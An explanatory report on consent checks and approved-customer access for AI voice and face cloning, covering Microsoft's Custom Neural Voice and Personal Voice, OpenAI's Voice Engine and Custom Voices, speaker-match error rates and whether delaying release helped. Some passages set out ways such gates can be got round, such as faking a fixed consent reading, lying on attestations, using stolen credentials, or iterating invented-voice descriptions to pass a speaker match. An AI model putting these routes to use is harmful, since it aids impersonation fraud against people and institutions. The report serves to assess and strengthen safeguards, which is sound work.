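# Consent checks and approved-user access for AI voice and face copying: the record, and what it shows about access controls

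## What a consent or use-case gate is meant to do

Voice cloning uses artificial intelligence to generate new speech in a particular person's voice. Systems in 2026 can do this from a few seconds of recorded speech, and related systems can put a person's face into a new image or video from a photograph or short clip. People use the technology for narration, for audio editing, and to give a familiar voice back to people who can no longer speak, but criminals also use it to impersonate people.

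Several developers have put conditions on the use of their voice and face copying tools. Some sell access only to organisations whose applications they approve, often for listed uses, and some require proof that the copied person has agreed. A gate is any condition a user must meet before a system will perform a given function. How well such gates work also matters for AI systems with dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity or biology, since restricting access is an obvious way to handle those too.

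A dying man's daughter may want to preserve his voice so that her children can go on hearing him read to them. A fraudster who has found a clip of him online may want to copy the same voice to call her and ask for money. Both would put the same kind of recording into the same software and get the same voice back.

Fraudsters do make such calls. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) describes Gary Schildhorn's testimony to a Senate panel. Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, got a tearful call from a "son" who had supposedly been in a car accident and was in jail. He was preparing to wire money to the supposed attorney when his real son called. Arshad (2026) reported a crueller version of the same scam in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*.

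### How the copying works

A text-to-speech model learns from many recordings paired with transcripts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model learns which sounds are most likely when someone reads a text aloud, across many voices, accents and styles. Once trained, it needs only some indication of which voice to use, and it can read any text aloud in a wide range of voices.

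*ZONOS2 Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes the voice to be copied from a sample recording. A separate network called a speaker encoder turns the recording into a list of 2,048 numbers, which capture the speaker's voice but also unwanted details such as background noise, pauses and the words in the clip. A further mathematical step keeps the differences between speakers, weakens the differences between recordings of the same speaker, and reduces the list to 1,024 numbers. The system places these numbers in front of the new text, and the main model generates the speech piece by piece, basing each piece on the speaker's numbers, the text and the audio so far. A decoder then turns the pieces into sound.

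The industry calls the result an instant clone because making it does not change the model. The clone can say things the father never said, so the daughter can use it to read a book aloud and the fraudster can use it to plead for bail. OpenAI's 2024 system needed 15 seconds of speech and a transcript of it, and newer systems need less. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) reports copying a voice from as little as 3 seconds of speech, by converting the sample into a sequence of short audio codes and placing them before the text. The encoder in *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) reduces a sample of any length to a fixed-size description and needs no transcript, so a voicemail greeting may well be enough.

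A professional clone takes more material and some retraining. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial Turkish service that trains a small add-on to its model on one to five minutes of a person's speech. Training takes about two minutes on one graphics processor. In a test with four speakers, the add-on raised the similarity between copy and original from 0.65 to 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match.

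*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested how convincing voice clones are by playing pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asking whether both came from the same person. Listeners answered "same" 59% of the time for a real recording and a clone of the same speaker, compared with 69% for two separate real recordings of one speaker and 26% for real recordings of two different people. In nearly four-fifths of trials, the listener could not name the speaker. A daughter knows her father's voice far better than that, so she might be harder to fool, but she would not be comparing recordings in a test. Schildhorn, for example, described being "in action mode".

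Face copying works similarly. An encoder turns one or more pictures into a numerical description of the face, which guides an image or video generator. Other systems transfer one person's expressions and lip movements onto another person's face. Voice and face copying are also merging. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) shows how to add a chosen person's voice to a model that generates video with sound. The method adds one new layer to the model and uses reference clips of 1.2 to 4 seconds in training.

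### Four questions

A developer who wants to admit the daughter and refuse the fraudster can ask who the user is, whether the copied person has agreed, what the copy is for, and what the system is about to produce.

An identity check doesn't reliably distinguish the daughter from the fraudster, because both have passports and a passport doesn't show whether its holder intends to deceive anyone. Its main value is making users traceable, which should deter people who fear the police and have no false papers.

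The clearest difference between the two cases is that the father has agreed to his daughter's plan and has never heard of the fraudster. But asking him distinguishes the cases only while he can answer. Once he has lost his speech or died, neither his daughter nor the fraudster can provide a recording of him agreeing.

It also matters what the speaker agrees to. In Microsoft's consent statement, the speaker gives a name and names the company that will "create and use a synthetic version of my voice". The statement does not mention what the voice will say or how long the company may use it. A father might agree to have his cloned voice read bedtime stories without agreeing to its use in a call to his bank. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) calls for a more durable form of consent that people can track, update and retract, which a single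 recording made at sign-up does not provide.

Fraudsters differ from legitimate users in their purpose, so a truthful answer about the intended use would be enough to identify them. But a developer learns only the declared purpose, and a fraudster can plausibly claim to be preserving a relative's voice. Perhaps for this reason, developers often screen by type of customer instead. OpenAI currently limits voices made from recordings to eligible customers, who have to go through its sales team. A rule like that will stop most fraudsters, but it will probably also stop a daughter who really does want to preserve a relative's voice, since she is a private person with one voice to copy and no business to describe.

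A developer can also check what the system produces at every use, instead of checking only once at the start. A filter might catch a script in which a father begs for bail money, but it would do much worse with "call me back, it's urgent", which real fathers often say. Labels and watermarks are also controls on output. OpenAI required the early partners testing Voice Engine, its voice-copying model, to tell listeners that the voice was artificial. The service run by Saygili and colleagues marks every response as AI-generated in its headers, the technical data sent with the audio. Someone who hears the voice over the phone never sees those headers, and the service does not yet watermark the sound itself.

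These checks all depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer can't ask users any of these questions after the download.

### The ladder of evidence

A developer must also decide how much evidence to demand for each question. The table ranks the usual forms of evidence roughly by how hard they are to fake, and applies each to the family.

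| Evidence demanded | Daughter, father can speak | Daughter, father cannot speak or has died | Fraudster with a clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation: the user states that the person agreed | Passes | Passes | Passes by lying |
| Consent statement: someone reads a set sentence aloud | Passes | Fails if honest | Passes by reading it in any voice |
| Speaker match: software compares that reading with the sample | Passes, unless illness has altered his voice too much | Fails | Needs a fake reading in the father's voice |
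| Live capture: the father reads an unpredictable sentence on the spot | Passes, if he is well enough to sit at a microphone | Fails | Needs a fake reading made within minutes |
| Identity papers | Passes | Passes | Needs false papers, or accepts the risk of tracing |
| Case-by-case human approval | Passes, slowly | May pass, with documents | Needs a story that survives questions |

Consent recordings and identity papers are used to check different things, so the middle column does not get steadily worse towards the bottom. Adding live capture does not help a family whose father can no longer speak, but a human reviewer who reads a hospital letter might approve his daughter's request.

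Until recently, companies usually relied on attestation, in which users tick a box or make a similar declaration. In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports found in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of six companies took no basic steps against unauthorised copying. IT Brew (2025) named the four as ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. Each let the investigators copy an employee's voice from existing audio after attestation alone. Descript, one of the other two, required a recorded consent statement, but Consumer Reports judged that easy to get round too.

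Speechify has since made its consent check stricter. Its developer API used to accept a name and an email address as proof of consent. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes the replacement, a single-use phrase that the speaker must read aloud soon after the company issues it. The company turned off the old method on 23 September 2026, but voices that customers had already cloned kept working. At first the software checked only the words. According to Speechify's *API* changelog, it now also compares the voice reading the phrase with the voice being cloned, so an account holder can no longer read the phrase on someone else's behalf.

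Alania-2 uses live capture only for professional clones. The speaker has 15 minutes to read a random Turkish sentence aloud in the browser, drawn from about three million combinations. A speech recogniser checks the words, and a speaker match compares the voice with the uploaded recordings. In one live test, the system rejected a different person within three seconds. For instant clones, as Saygili and colleagues acknowledge, the user's own statement is the only obstacle, and an instant clone is probably all a fraudster needs for a short, panicky phone call. The researchers plan to extend live verification to instant clones.

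A fraudster might try to pass live capture by generating the challenge sentence in the father's voice. Alania-2 refuses to synthesise any sentence it is currently using as a challenge, but it cannot stop someone from generating the sentence with another tool. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a downloadable model that copies a voice from a description of only 192 numbers and runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Tang and Groh expect that a bank's voice check trained in the usual way would accept clones as the customer, including some that human listeners would hear as a stranger. The same weakness plausibly affects a speaker match in a consent gate. If so, these checks become somewhat weaker each time the freely available models improve.

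Identity documents can be faked too. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes that, according to the FBI, scammers now use AI to generate identification documents as well as voices. A human reviewer can also be fooled, but can ask a follow-up question. However, human review takes staff time, and a dying man may not have weeks to wait for it.

### What counts as success

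A gate's value depends on how much misuse it stops, how much it merely moves to other tools, and how many legitimate users it shuts out.

Misuse stopped means frauds or other abuses that would have happened without the gate and did not happen anywhere. If a fraudster fails at one service and succeeds at the next, the first company has prevented misuse of its own product, but the fraud still happens. Good substitutes are available. In a four-language comparison with closed commercial systems, ZONOS3-Mini ranked second for similarity to the original speaker on clean recordings and first on everyday recordings. The downloadable Voxtral model beat ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of blind comparisons of cloned voices. Its licence forbids commercial use, but that will not deter a criminal. A fraudster who has to switch therefore loses some convenience but perhaps no quality, so a gate mostly stops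 people who lack the skill or persistence to look elsewhere.

The people a gate shuts out are harder to see because most of them leave. Even the Alania-2 speaker match wrongly rejects about one in 200 genuine readings. Other people cannot attempt the check at all. OpenAI lists consent phrases in sixteen languages, but Turkish is not among them, so someone who speaks only Turkish has no phrase to read.

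Companies can easily count refusals, but the count is a poor measure of how much harm a gate prevents. Speechify's interface returns separate refusal codes for a misread phrase, a silent or unreadable recording, a voice that does not match, and software that still uses the old consent method. Only the mismatched voice suggests an impostor, and even there the company warns that developers will trigger the code if they test their own product by reading the phrase against someone else's sample. A sick man who stumbles over the phrase four times adds four refusals. A fraudster who gives up after one attempt and downloads another model adds one, though the gate has prevented no harm. A would-be fraudster who sees the requirement and drops the idea adds none, even though the gate deterred him.

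Two totals for scam losses in 2025 cannot show whether a particular company's gate made a difference, because neither identifies the tool the criminals used. In a complaint asking regulators to investigate Speechify, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) cited $3.5 billion in reported American losses to impersonation scams, but that total is not limited to cloned voices. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that the FBI logged $893 million in AI-related losses, of which family-emergency scams with cloned voices made up just over $5 million. The FBI counts a case as AI-related only when the victim mentions AI, so its total may leave out victims who never learned that the voice was cloned.

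Outside testing gives firmer evidence of which gates a determined stranger could get past. Consumer Reports tested this directly by trying to copy a voice at six companies, though its test didn't measure how many strangers had actually got past them.

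## Microsoft's custom voices for approved customers

Since 2021, Microsoft has used most of the checks described above to screen customers for Custom Neural Voice, the voice-copying product in its Azure cloud service. The product became generally available in February 2021, after a preview that began in September 2019. Companies still had to submit an intake form and get approval before using it, as Wright explained in *Digital speech gets neural overhaul* (2021). Older text-to-speech systems needed 10,000 or more recorded lines to produce a fluent voice, and Microsoft said the new one took about a tenth of the effort.

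Many of the early customers were large companies with a character to voice. An approved actor recorded about 2,000 phrases for a Bugs Bunny that chats with visitors to an AT&T store in Dallas, according to Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?*. The insurer Progressive made a voice for Flo, the saleswoman in its advertisements. Consent is fairly easy to establish in cases like these, because the company has hired the speaker and both sides expect paperwork. Microsoft relied on a contract, approval of each customer, and a check that the voice in the actor's recorded consent matched the voice in the training audio. It also reviewed each proposed use, VentureBeat (2021) reported.

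### Getting approved

In June 2022 Microsoft brought the product under its wider Limited Access policy. Existing customers had to apply again and be approved by 30 June 2023 or lose the service. Microsoft denies any application sent from a personal email address. Applicants choose a use from a fixed list and normally get an answer in five to ten business days. They must also be "managed" customers, meaning they already work directly with a Microsoft account team, and Microsoft does not take requests to become one. Others may still apply, and Microsoft promises to contact them about any programme they could join. The managed-customer rule still applied in May 2026, when Microsoft's support staff quoted it to Amrutha M, who had asked in *Custom Avatar* (2026) about an unanswered application.

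The email rule alone would exclude the daughter and any fraudster who did not work for an approved company or have access to its account.

Microsoft approves nine kinds of use for Custom Neural Voice, including games, advertisements, phone menus and lessons, and prohibits all others. Five of the nine cover only a fictional brand or character voice. Real people's voices are allowed mainly for writers reading their own work and in tools for people with speech impairments. A company that makes speech devices could apply to copy the father's voice for his own use, provided it was already a managed customer.

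The contract covers some of what the consent statement leaves out. Customers must get the speaker's explicit written permission, and their agreement with the speaker must cover how long they may use the voice, for what purposes, and with what limits on content. They must also give the speaker Microsoft's explanation of the technology beforehand. But Microsoft only requires customers to warrant that they have the permission, so this check is an attestation, though one from a company that Microsoft knows and whose access it can end.

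### Recorded consent, short samples and avatars

Before training a voice, the customer must supply a recording of the speaker reading the consent statement. The speaker and company names must match the details on the form, and the language must match the training audio. For the studio-quality version, the customer must also select intended uses consistent with the original application, according to Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project*. Microsoft's instructions for its short-sample service allow customers to record the statement in its web portal or upload an existing recording, so the consent check does not require live capture.

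That short-sample service is Personal Voice, which QinyingLiao (2023) announced in *Azure AI Speech launches Personal Voice in preview*. It needed 60 seconds of speech and produced a copy in seconds. Microsoft says a professional voice takes about 30 minutes to 3 hours of recordings and 20 to 40 hours of computing. A newer model needs only a few seconds of audio, but Microsoft still requires the same application and recorded consent, according to its *MAI-Voice-1 Model Card* (2026).

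At launch, Microsoft allowed customers to use Personal Voice only for dubbing entertainment, or in apps where they controlled what the voice said and users could not share the output. Microsoft later added business content and video translation. It does not require a separate consent recording for video translation, even though the system may copy the voice of every speaker in the video. Collecting a statement from everyone in a film would be a lot of work, which may explain the exception. Without the recording, speakers depend on the customer's honesty and on Microsoft's choice of customer.

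The rules are stricter for customers who build Personal Voice into an app for the public. Microsoft's current code of conduct requires them to block existing recordings and to capture the training audio live, by having each user read a new script aloud in the app. Microsoft still lets the customers themselves submit a consent file recorded beforehand. The app's users may copy only their own voices and can withdraw them at any time.

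Custom avatars, which are synthetic videos of a real person speaking, also fall under Limited Access. Customers need the person's written permission, and must also supply a consent video if the avatar is made from a photograph. Microsoft adds watermarks and a record of the video's origin. In October 2026, Microsoft's *Turn enterprise knowledge into a personalized voice and avatar agent in minutes* presented a product that combines Personal Voice with a photo avatar in live conversation, so a business can now give a customer-service agent a real person's voice and face.

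### The ban on simulating politicians

Microsoft bars customers from simulating politicians or government officials "even with their consent". Wright quoted this rule from the code of conduct that accompanied the 2021 launch, when the rule covered only voices. A later version, Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech*, extended it to images. In February 2025, Microsoft replaced that document with a single code for its AI services, and the version dated 1 April 2025 keeps the ban. The April 2026 model card for MAI-Voice-1 refers customers to this code, so the ban also applies to Microsoft's newer voices.

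Consent protects the person whose voice is copied. A fake speech by a minister can also harm the people who hear it, and the minister cannot consent for them, so there is a reasonable case for a ban that applies even when the speaker consents. But the ban has no exception for illness. Read literally, it would prevent a mayor who was losing her speech from using Microsoft's service to keep her own voice, even though helping people with speech impairments is an approved use.

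The speaker match cannot enforce the ban because it compares two recordings with each other, not with a list of officials. Enforcement depends on someone noticing an official's name in the application or reporting the result.

Until the 2025 merger, the speech code prohibited using synthetic voices to lend authority to financial, health, legal, political or spiritual content. The current code has no equivalent line, although it still bans deception and impersonation without consent.

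### How the speaker match works

Microsoft's matching software, like the speaker encoders used for cloning, reduces a recording to a list of numbers, which the company calls a voice signature. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for text to speech*, the software takes one signature from the consent recording and another from randomly selected training audio, then checks that they match "with reasonable confidence". The random selection presumably makes it harder to get a stranger's recordings accepted by including a few clips of the person who agreed. A speech recogniser may also check that the speaker read the right words.

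A list of numbers can serve as a vector, an arrow pointing in some direction in a space with one dimension for each number. A standard way to compare two voices is to calculate the cosine of the angle θ between their vectors, a and b:

similarity = cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The term a · b is the sum we get by multiplying each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. Real signatures contain many numbers, but this example uses two. If the consent recording gives (3, 4) and the training audio gives (4, 3), then a · b is 12 + 12 = 24, each arrow has length 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The arrows are about 16 degrees apart. If the training audio gave (4, −3) instead, a · b would be 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity would be zero.

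Two recordings of one person rarely give identical vectors, since a cold or a different microphone changes the sound. The system therefore needs a threshold score above which it treats two voices as the same. Microsoft's *Characteristics and limitations of Speaker Recognition* explains the choice of threshold for the company's general speaker-recognition product, which used scores from 0 to 1 and a default threshold of 0.5. In its examples, the software accepts a genuine speaker who scores 0.8, but also accepts an impostor who scores 0.6 and rejects a genuine speaker who scores 0.4. A threshold of 0.7 would reject that impostor, but also any genuine speaker who scored 0.65.

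Microsoft scheduled that stand-alone product for retirement on 30 September 2025, but *What is speaker recognition?* noted that the change would not affect text to speech. Microsoft's 2026 instructions for Personal Voice still describe a speaker match, though it is less clear how consistently the company runs it. Microsoft's account of the 2021 launch described the match as a step before training could begin, but in its access terms the company only "reserves the right" to perform it. The documentation gives no threshold or error rates for the consent check.

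An example with invented figures shows why those rates matter. Suppose customers submit 100,000 applications to create a voice, and in 1% of them the consent recording and the training audio come from different people. The software accepts 1% of these mismatched pairs and refuses 2% of the matching ones.

| Result | Same speaker (99,000) | Different speakers (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 97,020 | 10 |
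| Refused | 1,980 | 990 |

The software catches 99% of mismatched applications, but two-thirds of its refusals are mistakes, because genuine applications outnumber mismatched ones by 99 to 1 and even a low error rate among them produces many wrong refusals. A stricter threshold might cut false acceptance to 0.1% and raise false rejection to 5%. Out of 100,000 applications, the software would then accept only one mismatched application but wrongly refuse 4,950 genuine ones. For each additional mismatch it stopped, it would wrongly refuse 330 more genuine applications.

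Someone whose voice is failing may not be able to read the statement again, as an actor in a studio could, and the match may also be less reliable for that person. Microsoft had not tested its speaker-recognition product on people with speech disorders or on anyone under 18, and had tuned it on only eight languages. Microsoft recommends that a human review doubtful results, such as when the software rejects a caller who has a sore throat.

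### What a match leaves open

In the example, a mismatch means ordinary recordings of two different people. A fake made to sound like the right person would probably get through more often. Microsoft warns that its speaker recognition is not designed to distinguish a live speaker from a recording, and suggests asking for random phrases where security matters. But its consent statement has fixed wording that anyone can look up, so a fraudster would have plenty of time to fake it in the father's voice.

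To fool the consent check that way, though, he would already need a working copy of the voice. He could use that copy to call the daughter without Microsoft's service, so fooling the check would gain him at most a better one.

Even when both recordings are genuine, a match shows only that the same person made them. An actor may have read the statement because an employer insisted, or without realising that a Personal Voice copy can speak in about 100 languages. The software cannot detect either problem, or predict whether a company that cloned a narrator's voice for audiobooks will later use it in a misleading advertisement.

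Microsoft keeps some evidence for investigating misuse. According to its data and privacy terms, it keeps the consent recording for as long as necessary to protect the service and may keep a copy of the voice model. It keeps the voice signatures only until verification is finished. It does not store the text or audio when a customer generates speech in real time. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means Microsoft may be able to show who created a voice without having any record of what it was used to say. Watermarks in Personal Voice audio help by identifying the voice used, but Microsoft offers the watermark detector only to eligible customers, so a person who gets a suspicious call cannot use it.

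### The evidence on performance

There appear to be no published cases of fraud using one of these approved voices. This could mean that the access controls work, that fraudsters never applied, or that victims never found out which tool had produced the voice. Microsoft's documentation gives no totals for applications, refusals, failed matches or withdrawn approvals, which would help distinguish these explanations. Consumer Reports did not include Microsoft among the six companies it tested, and a similar test would be difficult because an investigator would first need to become a managed customer.

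Customer approval probably keeps out more fraudsters than the speaker match does, because most would never get far enough to submit a recording. How much fraud it prevents overall is less clear, because fraudsters can download substitutes. Microsoft itself has released an open-weight speech model, VibeVoice, outside this application process.

The evidence of inconvenience to customers is more direct, though it comes from a few complaints. When Amrutha M reported hearing nothing about an avatar application, a Microsoft support worker replied the same day that approval typically took one to two weeks and sometimes longer. Seventeen days later, another said that only managed customers were eligible. In *How to get limited access rights for Custom Neural Voice*, マイケル山口 described being refused on a free trial account, upgrading on support's advice, and being refused again on the paid account.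 A third customer, whose question appears in Microsoft's *525 questions with Azure AI Speech tags*, still could not train a voice two weeks after being approved.

People usually post on help forums when something has gone wrong, so these complaints don't show how common the problems are. But they suggest that Microsoft could save some applicants time, and perhaps money, by making its eligibility rules clearer at the start.

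Approving customers also offers little protection if someone else can log in as them. In January 2025, Masada's *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* announced a Microsoft lawsuit against a group that had allegedly used stolen customer credentials to access AI services and resell that access.

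## OpenAI's Voice Engine, from withheld preview to restricted product

Unlike Microsoft, which sold voice copying to approved customers from the start, OpenAI at first kept it off the market while telling the public that it had the technology. OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022 and later said it had tested the model internally on a mix of public and private voice samples. In the summer of 2023 it began showing policymakers what the model could do. That September it used Voice Engine for the voices in ChatGPT, and in November it released a text-to-speech service for developers with six preset voices.

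Each of those preset voices was a copy made from 15 seconds of a professional actor's speech. Simon Willison (2024), a software developer who had built a tool on the service, was surprised to learn this, although he already knew that a short clip could produce a good clone. Developers had therefore been using the copying model since 2023, but they could not give it their own voice samples.

OpenAI came close to releasing that function too. According to BGR, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch, the company had set prices and planned to launch it as Custom Voices on 7 March 2024, for 100 developers whose apps had a "social benefit" or used the technology in "innovative and responsible" ways. It postponed the launch and, on 29 March, announced a small preview without opening sign-ups.

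OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) described the partners who had been testing Voice Engine since late 2023. Age of Learning used it to voice lessons for children, and HeyGen used it to translate videos while keeping the speaker's voice. Dimagi used it to give community health workers in Kenya spoken feedback in their own languages. Other partners used it in a communication app for people who cannot speak and a hospital pilot for patients losing their speech. Partners had to get the original speaker's explicit and informed consent, and could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored its use.

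In the same announcement, OpenAI said that any broad release of such technology should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice. It said there should also be a "no-go voice list" to block new voices that sounded too much like prominent people.

Broader access took more than 20 months. In June 2024 OpenAI said it would also restrict GPT-4o, a newer model that could produce speech directly, to preset voices. By the following spring OpenAI was "exploring ways" for developers to bring their own voices, according to its *Introducing our next-generation audio models*. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates the launch of Custom Voices for eligible customers to 15 December 2025. The product ran on newer models but had the name OpenAI had planned to use in March 2024. A week later Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, presented it as a way for organisations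 to speak to customers in a "unique brand voice".

### The current gate

Customers still have to go through OpenAI's sales team. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) repeated this rule in September 2026, when the company opened its latest voice model to developers. Once OpenAI enables the feature for an organisation, the customer uploads two recordings.

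In the first recording, the speaker reads a fixed sentence, claiming to be "the owner of this voice" and agreeing that OpenAI may use it to create a synthetic voice model. The check fails if the speaker departs from the script at all. The second recording is the sample to be copied, which can last up to 60 seconds and, for GPT-Live, must contain at least five seconds of speech. OpenAI rejects the request if the two recordings come from different speakers. Microsoft uses the same kind of speaker match. OpenAI's guide to custom voices gives no error rates for its own match.

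OpenAI's consent sentence is less specific than Microsoft's because it doesn't name the customer. If an actor reads it for a language-learning company, the recording doesn't show which company the consent was for. An advertiser with its own approved account could therefore pass the speaker match if it obtained both recordings. Preventing that would depend on the actor's contract with the customer and on OpenAI's judgement about which customers to approve. Both recordings are also ordinary uploads, so the speaker doesn't have to be present.

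Each organisation can create at most 20 voices from recordings. That is enough for a company with a few brand characters or a fraudster targeting one family, but it stops a customer from building an app in which thousands of people clone their own or each other's voices. During the preview, OpenAI dealt with that risk by forbidding such apps.

In 2024, OpenAI proposed two safeguards, a check that speakers knowingly provide their voices and a no-go list. The consent recording and speaker match cover most of the first, but they cannot show that the speaker understood how the voice would be used. The guide does not mention a no-go list.

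### Inventing a voice

On 16 October 2026, OpenAI released a second way to make a voice, called prompt-to-voice, to every customer of its API, the interface through which developers use its models. The customer describes a voice, such as a calm adult with an American accent and a mid-range pitch, and the system generates it. The description can also cover how raspy, loud, fast or distinctive the voice should be. OpenAI does not ask for a consent recording because the system has no recording to copy.

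| | Voice from a recording | Voice from a description |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Customers approved through sales | All API customers |
| What the customer supplies | Consent recording and matching sample | Written description |
| Limit per organisation | 20 voices | 100 voices |
| Main content rule | The speaker must have agreed | No children's voices, and no requests to imitate a named person or fictional character |

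Looser controls on invented voices make sense if the main danger is impersonation of a particular person. A cloned voice is useful to a fraudster because, for example, a daughter recognises it as her father's and trusts him. She has no reason to trust an invented voice presented as his, and it won't normally match the voiceprint his bank has stored. An invented voice also doesn't copy an identifiable person whose consent would be needed.

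Much fraud works without a familiar voice, though. *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026) describes callers who use synthetic speech to pose as bank staff, payment processors or the police. Few people know what their bank's fraud department sounds like, so any calm, professional voice will do. Since 2 November 2026, all organisations using OpenAI's API have been able to use GPT-Live to place outgoing phone calls. OpenAI requires customers to tell listeners that the speech is AI-generated, but a fraudster would ignore that. A consent check could not stop this kind of fraud, so protection has to come from monitoring accounts and calls.

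A customer could use a tool for inventing voices to copy a real one by describing it without naming its owner. They could write out a famous actor's accent, pitch, huskiness and pace, listen to the result, and adjust the description until it sounded right. Creating a voice is free and listening to it costs $0.05 a minute, so listening to 100 candidates for a minute each would cost $5.

Suppose the chance that any one of these voices is close enough to the target to pass a speaker match is p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n voices passes is:

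1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p were one in 1,000, an invented figure, 100 attempts would give about a 10% chance of success, and if p were one in 100, the chance would be 63%. A careful description and repeated adjustment would presumably raise p, though passing a speaker match is easier than convincing someone who knows the target well. A fraudster who already had a clip of the father would not need this method, because a downloadable cloning model could copy the voice directly. The method would suit someone who wanted a celebrity sound-alike from a respectable supplier, perhaps for an advertisement.

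OpenAI's rule against naming a person in the description wouldn't catch this. The no-go list might, because OpenAI would compare the finished voice with those of prominent people, whatever the customer had written. But such a list is hard to run. If a voice that imitated no one had a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly matching any given person on the list, then by the same formula a list of 1,000 people would block about 63% of such voices. OpenAI would need a much stricter threshold or a short list, and neither would protect the father, because he isn't famous enough to be on it.

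Other OpenAI products blur the distinction. OpenAI's *Text to speech* lists "Impressions" among the qualities that a written prompt can control in one of the company's speech models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's new voice AI models gpt-4o-transcribe let you add speech* describes an earlier dispute in which the actor Scarlett Johansson objected that a preset ChatGPT voice sounded like her.

### Did the delay buy time?

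A common argument for withholding a dangerous capability is that society will eventually have to live with it, but banks, lawmakers and the public need time to prepare. Withholding it helps only if people cannot easily get the same capability elsewhere and someone uses the time to build defences.

OpenAI's own case for withholding Voice Engine relied at least as much on warning people. The company hoped the preview would show the need for "societal resilience" and said people should understand where the technology was heading "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not". A warning can be useful even if rivals already sell the capability. But a company can warn people without delaying its product, so any benefit from the warning is weak evidence for withholding it.

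The first condition was not met from the start. Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024), an Associated Press report, noted on the day of the announcement that several start-ups already sold voice cloning, some of it to the public. The release that OpenAI had postponed was also limited to 100 selected developers, so it would probably have given very few criminals access. The delay therefore did little to reduce the supply of voice cloning.

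Whether anyone used the time is a separate question. OpenAI named four things it wanted to encourage, and their progress by 2026 was uneven.

Some banks authenticate callers by comparing their speech with a stored voiceprint, and OpenAI wanted them to phase this out. Almost 16 months later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that accepting a voiceprint was "a crazy thing to still be doing", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive ‘fraud crisis’* (2025).

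Banks and investment firms continued to use voice authentication, and others were just starting to. In mid-2026 Chase's *Security as unique as your voice* still offered the service to most customers, and Fidelity still told customers that a voiceprint "cannot be duplicated". Piedmont Advantage Credit Union's *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!* announced a new service for the beginning of 2026, with automatic enrolment and a voiceprint it called "virtually impossible to fake or duplicate".

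Some suppliers did leave the business, but their reasons seem to have been mainly commercial. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* gives 20 May 2026 as the date Amazon would end support for its product, and Google had removed its equivalent from its website the previous summer. Matt Smallman, a consultant interviewed by Mitchell (2025) in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*, said that the two products had never fitted the market well, and that better synthetic speech had raised the risk to the companies' reputations and made it easier for them to leave. Simon Marchand, another consultant, told Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* that Amazon "didn't know what it was doing with voice biometrics". The headline indicates that Amazon referred customers to Pindrop,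 another company in the same business, so it evidently wasn't telling them to give up on voiceprints.

It's debatable how much safer customers would be without voice checks. Chase and Fidelity use other methods, including security questions, when a voice check fails. As Mitchell points out, fraudsters who talk customers into revealing information are a much greater threat to security questions than to voice checks. Mitchell still sees a place for voice checks alongside other forms of proof, a more moderate position than OpenAI's.

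**Policies protecting voices.** Tennessee's governor signed a law against unauthorised AI imitation of people's voices eight days before OpenAI announced the Voice Engine preview. More rules followed, but as the European Union rolled out its AI Act in August 2026, Jakimenko (2026) complained in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks* of a "gaping hole" where rules on identity verification should have been. OpenAI's demonstrations to policymakers may have influenced some of these rules, but they started in 2023 and did not depend on withholding the product afterwards.

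**Public education.** The preview received wide press coverage, so some people probably learned from it that 15 seconds of speech was enough to copy a voice. People were also learning this from actual misuse. The Associated Press report on the preview mentioned robocalls that had imitated President Biden before New Hampshire's primary that year. Goldstein and Sattar report that banks have begun warning customers about impersonation, and cite surveys in which roughly 85% of consumers no longer answer calls from unknown numbers. Ignoring these calls is a kind of adaptation, but it makes people miss calls from hospitals and schools, and it doesn't help when a caller fakes a familiar number. This evidence does not isolate the effect of OpenAI's announcement, let alone of its delay.

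**Tracing the origin of media.** OpenAI can claim the most direct progress here, because it did some of the work itself. Supported audio from GPT-Live has carried a SynthID watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect, since 31 July 2026, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Anyone can check an audio file with OpenAI's public tool, whereas Microsoft restricts its detector to eligible customers. The daughter would still need a recording of the suspicious call, and the tool would find nothing if the fraudster had used another company's model without OpenAI's markers.

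Goldstein and Sattar suggest that a missing watermark could become a warning sign for banks. On its own it would be a poor one, because real human speech has no watermark either, and a bank relying on it would flag every genuine customer.

The public checking tool came more than seven months after OpenAI widened access to Custom Voices. The update covered only GPT-Live, although voices made from recordings also work in several other OpenAI services. Tracing seems to have advanced as part of releasing voice products, so that progress is hard to attribute to withholding Voice Engine.

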